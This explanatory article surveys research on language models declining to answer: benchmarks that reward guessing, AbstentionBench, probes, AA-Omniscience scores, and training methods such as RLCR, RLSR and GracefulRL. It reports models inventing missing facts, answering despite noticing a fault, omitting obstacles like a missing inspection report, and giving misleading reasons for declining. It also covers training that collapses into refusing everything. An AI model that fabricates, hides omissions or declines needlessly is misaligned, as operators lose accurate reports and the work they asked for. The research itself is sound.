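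Developers measure success in a way that rewards guessing over declining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. On an ordinary exam, the guesser scores higher, 64 to 60, despite its 36 wrong answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that researchers checked, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking guide suggests that a refusal may score lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

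### Objections to this account

Many models can now look facts up, which reduces errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong marking still favours guessing when a search doesn't settle the question. They also argue that the main benchmarks have to change their marking, because the few existing tests that penalise false answers can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

Both replies seem right, but they concern incentives. The paper doesn't measure how much of the guessing in released models comes from the way benchmarks are marked. It reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The charts show that post-training can worsen calibration, but the cause may be something other than benchmark marking, such as developers rewarding answers that people liked.

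The theory also largely leaves out faulty questions. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, but gets an answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the question shows that the answer is wrong, so the answer doesn't count as an error under their definition.

### Questions without an answer

AbstentionBench, the test that includes the dog owner's question about prednisone, concentrates on faulty and unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 of them, covering six situations:

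- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background supplied with the question lacks a necessary fact.
- It is unclear what the person wants to know.

For three of the datasets, the researchers took ordinary maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

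The main comparison included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 32B and several Llama models. The models declined almost every time on one set of questions about things nobody knows, and almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made hardly any difference. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the two declined at almost the same average rate.

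Training models to reason made them worse at declining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found an average drop of 24% in how often they declined when they should. The reasoning models often invented the missing background. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Allowing more reasoning generally made them worse at declining, though it improved accuracy on questions that had answers.

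The researchers also tested versions of one model, Tülu 3, saved at different stages of post-training. The model declined less often after the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. This fits the exam explanation if a refusal earned no reward during that stage. Models declined more often when given a carefully written system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question), so part of the problem may be that nobody had told them declining was allowed.

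Small differences between models on this benchmark mean little, because another language model judged whether each response counted as declining, and it agreed with people on only 88% of a sample. The tested models date from early 2025 or earlier. Newer models vary widely in the UtilityBench results described earlier, but that benchmark uses different questions, so it can't show how much models have improved since AbstentionBench.

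### Noticing the fault and answering anyway

A model might answer a faulty question because it doesn't notice the fault, or because it notices and answers anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tried to distinguish these two causes in five small open reasoning models. They used maths problems that had been altered to be unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition. They told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

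| Model | Declined, competition-style problems | Declined, simpler word problems | Declined, competition-style problems, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 31% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 48% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 50% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 80% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 82% | 78% |

When the models failed to decline, some invented the missing fact. Others repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that the problem seemed to lack information.

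The researchers interrupted these failed attempts partway through and asked the model for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model could then correctly decline. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unsolvable, and many explanations were correct. This is weaker evidence, because the request itself reveals that the problem has a fault.

Probes of the models' internal activity provide better evidence, since they involve no leading question. Liu and colleagues trained such probes to separate solvable problems from unsolvable ones, and by the end of the reasoning most were right more than 80% of the time. The last column of the table gives the results when a monitor used such signals to steer a model towards declining. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most about 2.5 percentage points, and in one model it rose slightly.

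A probe of this quality might still raise too many false alarms in practice. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions that controllers ask are faulty, and a probe is right 80% of the time on both faulty and sound questions. It would flag 40 faulty questions and 190 sound ones. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more faults. Deliberately damaged maths problems may also be easier to recognise as faulty than a controller's question about a line that went out of service that morning.

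Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for questions about people. A "can't answer" circuit is active by default, and a familiar name switches it off. The model can then invent an answer if it recognises the name but lacks the particular fact. A language model in a control room might similarly decline to give the rating of an electrical transformer from an unknown manufacturer but invent one for a famous brand.

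The two studies describe different failures. In Liu and colleagues' models, the sign of a fault is present but too weak to stop the answer. In Anthropic's model, familiarity removes a refusal that would otherwise have happened. In both cases, whether the model answers depends on something other than its grounds for answering, which helps explain why more capable models aren't automatically better at declining.

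### Standings in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests whether models decline when they don't know a fact. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm where the researchers work, released a revised version in October 2026.

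Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines two measures. The net score is, in effect, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining neither gains nor loses points. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

This is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it either answered wrongly or left undecided. It differs greatly from the share of all answers that are wrong, as the following figures for four leading models show. The percentages of wrong and undecided answers are calculated from the published scores.

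| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers and also the most wrong ones. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Carbon had the highest net score, 54, under a rule where a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains. With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 would lead. If each wrong answer lost 19 points, the penalty used earlier for a 95% threshold, only Argon would score above zero.

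Not every new model declines more often than its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, had a hallucination rate of 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in factual accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

High accuracy can raise the hallucination rate. Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions. If one answers 50 correctly and the other 80, their rates are 20% (10 of the remaining 50) and 50% (10 of the remaining 20), even though an operator would see the same number of errors from each. Conversely, a model that knows little can have a low rate. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%, which such a model can achieve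 by declining nearly everything.

Each row of the table is also only one point on a risk–coverage curve. Opus 5.5 might match Carbon if a developer told it to decline more often, or it might be unable to tell which of its answers are doubtful. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by stating a confidence threshold in the instructions, varying it, and seeing whether accuracy and errors change as they should. Nor does the table show missed guidance, since Argon left half of the questions without a full answer and the figures don't show how many of them it would have got right.

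The best scores have risen a great deal. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Carbon scored 54 on the revised version, which is harder for most models because it removed questions that had become too easy. Models are unlikely to have improved by memorising the published questions, because they did almost equally well on the secret ones.

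### Does a leaderboard now reward declining?

AA-Omniscience is also relevant to the claim that benchmarks reward guessing, because it counts towards the Intelligence Index, a widely used general ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the index's weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest. If the second part of the score is 1 minus the hallucination rate, the model earns 5 points for accuracy and 5 for the second part, or 10 of the 15 available. If it instead guesses on ten of the questions it had declined and gets three right, its accuracy rises to 53%, but its hallucination rate rises from 0% to about 15%, and its total falls to about 9.6. For this model, a guess raises the total only if it has roughly an even chance of being right.

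That is a real change from ordinary exam marking, and developers can gain from it. In September 2026, under an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed part of the model's gains to fewer hallucinations. But the 5% is small compared with everything else developers try to improve. GPT-6.2 Astra rose to second place overall even though its hallucination rate went up, so developers can still climb the ranking without improving this behaviour.

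### Longer answers and incomplete advice

AA-Omniscience tests models on short questions with known answers, but operators usually want longer replies. If a reply contains ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the whole reply is correct only about 60% of the time. Chakrabarti found that a model can also build on its own mistakes, making more false claims after an earlier one. Tests of long exchanges, such as HalluHard, can therefore rank models differently from AA-Omniscience. A model that declines when it should on questions about single facts may never reach a clear point to decline in a conversation, because it has already begun to answer.

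Longer advice often fails by leaving something out. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many of the answers as reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also gave rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Someone in Scotland who asked about a benefit could get an answer that is true in England, when the chatbot should have asked where they lived or given the answer for each nation. A test that only marked the answer true or false could miss this omission.

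Coding agents (models that work on software by reading files and running programs) can leave out important information too. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about code, because it was more likely to omit key facts. An advisor might also fail to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, which is particularly dangerous because the recommendation looks complete. Suppose a controller asks whether a line can carry extra load, and the advisor is supposed to check the inspection report first. If the report is missing and the advisor recommends "wait" without saying so, the controller will assume that someone has ruled out corrosion. If the recommendation happens to be right, a test of accuracy won't detect the omission. A confidence threshold may not help either, since the load and temperature alone could justify a high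 confidence score.

Some professional benchmarks now penalise serious fabrications more heavily. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test, developed with the legal AI company Harvey, of 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Work that meets every other requirement receives no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This penalises an agent for inventing a missing document, but doesn't necessarily reward it for reporting that the document is missing. Artificial Analysis has also introduced an index that includes exam questions with an option to decline.

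A designer can guard against obstacles the model fails to mention by having the software, rather than the model, list every file the advisor tried and failed to open. The controller would then learn about the missing inspection report even if the model didn't mention it.

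## Can a model be trained to decline at the right moments?

Software can report a missing file, but only the model can judge whether it has enough information to answer. Developers have tried to train that judgment directly. The simplest method is fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on selected examples.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had language models answer every question in a training set. The researchers added "I am sure" to the correct answer where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong, then trained the model on the result. They call declining a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, but their evidence was mixed. They scored how well each model ranked its right answers above its wrong ones, from 0 to 100. On factual questions from subjects left out of training, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3 after this training and 64.1 after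 ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 after this training and 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Other developers train a model to answer "I don't know" to the questions it previously got wrong, which can make it decline too often. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that such training cut accuracy by more than a third on two sets of questions, from 45.05% to 28.57% on trivia and from 24.65% to 15.93% on real search questions.

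Zhu and colleagues give two reasons. First, very similar questions can get opposite labels because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. Second, the model changes during training while the labels stay the same. After Llama 3 8B was briefly fine-tuned on questions it already answered well, its chance of answering correctly rose on 69% of the questions where that chance had been below half. An "I don't know" label for such a question may be out of date before training ends.

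### A reward for declining

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels. The model attempts each problem many times, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer can give a reward of 1 for a right answer, c for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, with c between 0 and 1. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is p if it answers and c if it declines, so it should decline when p is below c. This is Chow's rule again, and the grid advisor's threshold of 83% corresponds to c = 0.83.

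In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) set c at 0.1, so guessing still earns more reward on average than declining if the guess has more than a 10% chance of being right. They made a quarter of the maths problems in training unanswerable. In one version of the method, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers to trivia questions fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, while its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

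In another model, MiMo-7B, most of the drop in wrong answers came within the first 40 training steps, and accuracy rose mainly after that. Models learn to stop answering much faster than they learn to answer correctly, which becomes a problem when c is higher.

### Why the right reward can still fail

Suppose c, the reward for declining, is 0.4 and a new model solves 20% of problems. Declining earns twice as much as trying on average, so training pushes the model to decline, even on problems it could have learned to solve. In principle it could start trying again later, but *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why it may not.

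Training changes a model in proportion to the gradient, which measures how much a small change would raise the average reward. That average is

probability of success + c × probability of declining.

Arora and colleagues prove that its gradient shrinks towards zero as any single outcome becomes certain. For a model that can only succeed, decline or err, the push towards success is the probability of success times 1 minus the average reward. If the model declines 98% of the time and succeeds and errs 1% of the time each, the push is 0.01 × 0.598, or about 0.006. If successes and errors each fall to 0.01%, the push is about 0.00006.

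The number of attempts limits learning too, because the usual methods compare the rewards of several attempts at the same problem. If a model declines 999 times in 1,000, a batch of 32 attempts will consist entirely of refusals 97% of the time. The refusals in such a batch all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

Arora and colleagues demonstrated the collapse with a small network that moves through a 15 × 15 maze. Reaching the goal within 50 steps counts as a success, going to an easily reached safe square counts as declining, and hitting a wall or running out of time counts as an error. When trained with a standard method and c = 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. At c = 0.2, which is close to the network's initial success rate, it still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every value tested from 0.3 upwards, it always went to the safe square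 and never solved another maze.

The obvious remedy of keeping c just below the model's current success rate, and raising it as the model improves, failed to keep Qwen3-4B declining on maths problems. The model declined about 30% of the time at first, but almost never after about 850 steps.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another way to avoid the collapse is to make the model answer every question during training and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

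a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model's answer has an 80% chance of being right. The model scores 0.64 on average if it states 80% confidence, 0.60 if it states 100%, and 0.55 if it states 50%. In general, if an answer has a chance p of being right, a model that honestly states p as its confidence scores p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

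Some penalties can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest one. If the developer replaces the squared error with the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct scores an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs. They compared RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points with ordinary training and 3 with RLCR, while accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%). Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the gap only to 34 points, so most of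 the improvement came from the reward.

On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with RLCR, 46 with ordinary training and 40 with no extra training. That is an improvement, but a designer still couldn't safely apply an 83% threshold to confidences that are off by 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

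When Damani and colleagues trained on maths instead, a separate classifier that judged the ordinary model's answers was as well calibrated as RLCR on maths problems and better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). But the classifier requires running a second large model, and it ranked answers less well than RLCR on other subjects.

### Rewarding the right order

A threshold needs right answers to rank above wrong ones, which calibration doesn't ensure. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* therefore rewards the ranking itself. Its method, RLSR, is based on AURC, the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. It ranks n answers from least to most confident and gives the answer in position r a weight of

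1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − r + 1).

The model earns this weight if the answer is right and loses it if the answer is wrong. For the five cases used earlier to explain AURC, the rewards are:

| Confidence | Highest | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Reward | +2.28 | +1.28 | −0.78 | +0.45 | −0.20 |

The two penalties add up to 0.98, and dividing by five gives the AURC of 0.197 calculated earlier. AURC alone doesn't reward right answers, so RLSR adds a reward for them, which encourages the model to separate them clearly from wrong ones. If the model swapped its confidences in the third and fourth cases, its total reward would rise from 3.03 to 3.70.

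The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of multi-paragraph questions that Damani and colleagues used:

| Training | AURC, same task | Accuracy of the most confident 10%, same task | Confidence gap, same task | AURC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 46.0% | 57 points | 0.44 |
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 56 points | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 53.5% | 5 points | 0.46 |
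| RLSR | 0.44 | 66.0% | 24 points | 0.41 |

RLSR ranked answers best, while RLCR's stated confidence was the most accurate. On these results, RLSR is the better choice for a designer who sets the threshold from held-out cases, but RLCR is better for one who shows the operator a probability. RLSR also had the lowest AURC when the researchers trained on maths and when they used Llama 3.1 8B.

RLSR's advantage on other tasks depended on how many answers it ranked at once. The results in the table are for groups of 1,536 answers. With groups of 1,024 or 512, the AURC on other tasks was 0.47 or 0.48, worse than with no extra training. Most of the worsening was on maths questions.

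The researchers also tested the models on medical exam questions, which none had seen in training, and looked for a threshold that would give 75% accuracy. The model trained only on right answers couldn't reach that target at any threshold. RLCR answered 1.4% of the questions with 72.2% accuracy, and RLSR answered 3.0% with 78.9% accuracy, so either model would leave a doctor to handle at least 97% of the questions alone. The accuracy figures come from 13 right out of 18 for RLCR and 30 right out of 38 for RLSR, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

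### Keeping success worth pursuing

GracefulRL, the method that Arora and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps declining as an option but replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error).

Only success counts when c = 0, and only avoiding errors counts when c = 1. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training always pushes the model strongly to make rare successes more common. In the three-option example with c = 0.4, the push towards success is now about 0.6, whether the model succeeds 1% or 0.01% of the time.

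The method gives more weight to rare outcomes. Suppose 32 attempts at a problem produce one success, 27 refusals and four errors. With c = 0.4 and the researchers' usual settings for language models, the success gets about 23 times as much weight as each refusal, compared with 2.5 times under the three-level reward.

The proof covers the exact gradient, but real training estimates it from a limited number of attempts. If every attempt fails, training has no success to reinforce. In the maze with c = 0.8, runs with 16 or 32 attempts still collapsed, and only those with 64 kept solving some mazes.

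The logarithms also change the model's ideal behavior. Suppose every attempt at a problem has the same probability p of being right. Under the three-level reward, the model should always decline if p is below c. Under the new formula, it should still answer a share (1 − c) / (1 − p) of the time. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, that is about 22% of the time. These extra attempts help the model keep learning, but an operator who asked such a question might get an answer that is 90% likely to be wrong.

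### Results on maths and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on maths problems, using five values of c. Each value had its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". One model learned all five levels of caution, so a user could choose among them.

On AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, the most cautious setting reduced the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the boldest setting answered every problem, it got 20.9% right, while the cautious setting got 17.8% right and declined 73.3%. Declining at random until only 8.9% of problems were answered wrongly would have left about 2.4% answered correctly, so the model chose well which problems to decline.

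However, about a third of the answers it still gave were wrong, although at c = 0.8 it should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. Under the three-level reward with c = 0.8, the average reward in the cautious setting would be about 0.76 per problem, compared with 0.80 for declining everything. Its answers are useful only if the operator can accept a threshold below about 67%.

The 79.1% also comes from a setting where the model was told to guess. RLCR with a threshold is a fairer comparison, and GracefulRL had more successes and fewer errors than it did on the combined maths tests. But RLCR worked poorly here. The smaller model only stated confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, and the larger model's accuracy on AIME peaked about halfway through training and then fell.

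In Minesweeper, a player uncovers squares on a grid while avoiding hidden mines. Arora and colleagues trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to play on a 6 × 6 board with six mines, then tested it on 500 new boards with a limit of 12 turns. Running out of turns without hitting a mine counted as declining.

| Training | Boards solved | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 67.4% | 17.0% |
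| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| Standard method with three-level reward, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

With c = 0.5, the model solved more boards and made fewer errors than the model trained only to succeed. The success-only model made most of its errors late in the game, when a safe move earned nothing unless the model could still finish the board. Arora and colleagues suggest that being cautious also led the cautious model to safer positions from which it could win.

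Every board could be solved without guessing, so the errors occurred because the model reasoned incorrectly or didn't follow the required format. A control room also has ambiguous cases, which reasoning can't resolve. The table appears to show one training run per setting, so another run might give a different gain in boards solved.

### Does it carry over to faulty questions?

A model trained to decline hard maths problems might still answer questions that lack necessary information. Arora and colleagues tested this with 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, the collection of answerable and unanswerable questions described earlier. They scored refusals by F1, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. The maths-trained model's average F1 rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 0.590.

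So the model declines more faulty questions when told to be careful, even though its training rewarded refusals only for maths problems. But 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so declining every question would give an F1 of about 0.62 on the whole sample. The comparison is rough because the published scores are averages over 20 datasets. Much of the increase could therefore come from declining more questions of every kind, answerable ones included. The maths-trained model was also told it could reply "I don't know", and the paper describes no such instruction for the ordinary model.

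Arora and colleagues point out that AbstentionBench doesn't distinguish questions that nobody could answer from questions that are too hard for the model. If the model declines the question about the dog's prednisone, the reason may be that the weight is missing or that medical questions are difficult for it. The difference matters to the owner, who could supply the weight if told it was missing. A better test would pair equally difficult questions, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, and check whether the model declines only the incomplete one.

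Other training methods raise the same doubt. After Wang and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-4B declined at least 93% of a set of unanswerable general questions, up from 53.9%. But that test left out the answerable questions, so it couldn't detect needless refusals. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) used balanced sets that included false premises and invented concepts. The version of its model that declined ordinary factual questions most often also caught the most unanswerable ones. This could reflect better judgment or a general readiness to decline.

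### Judgment or habit?

The AIME results are the best evidence that training can teach a model to judge its own chances of being right, because a model that had merely learned to decline more often would have lost far more right answers. RLCR's better ranking on unfamiliar subjects suggests that some of this ability carries over. But neither result shows that a model declines at the correct threshold.

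Some of the behaviour may still be habit, since none of the tests on faulty questions ruled out a general tendency to decline. A model's stated reasons for declining don't settle this, because they can be misleading. In one example from Arora and colleagues, the model gave "the time allowed" as one reason for declining a coin problem, although the prompt set no time limit. An operator who believed that explanation might ask again with more time, when the real problem was that the model had no workable method.

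A designer should therefore check a trained model's refusals on held-out cases from the advisor's own task. RLCR and RLSR make this easier because they produce a score, so the designer can move the threshold without retraining, for example when the queue of declined cases grows. GracefulRL builds the threshold into the model, so the user can choose only among the levels of caution the model learned. But it can teach an advisor when to stop during a series of actions, where a confidence score for the finished answer would come too late.

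None of these experiments involved an operator, and the reward for declining did not depend on how often the person taking over would be right. A developer could add the operator's past accuracy to the reward, as learning to defer does.

The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of them needed a checker that could mark each answer automatically. A grid simulator could serve as the checker, but only for failures that it represents correctly. The tests on other subjects each used a fixed set of questions, so they don't show what happens when a line corrodes or a supplier updates the model after training. Arora and colleagues also did not test coding agents or long tasks. In such tasks, declining safely may require the model to undo what it has already done.
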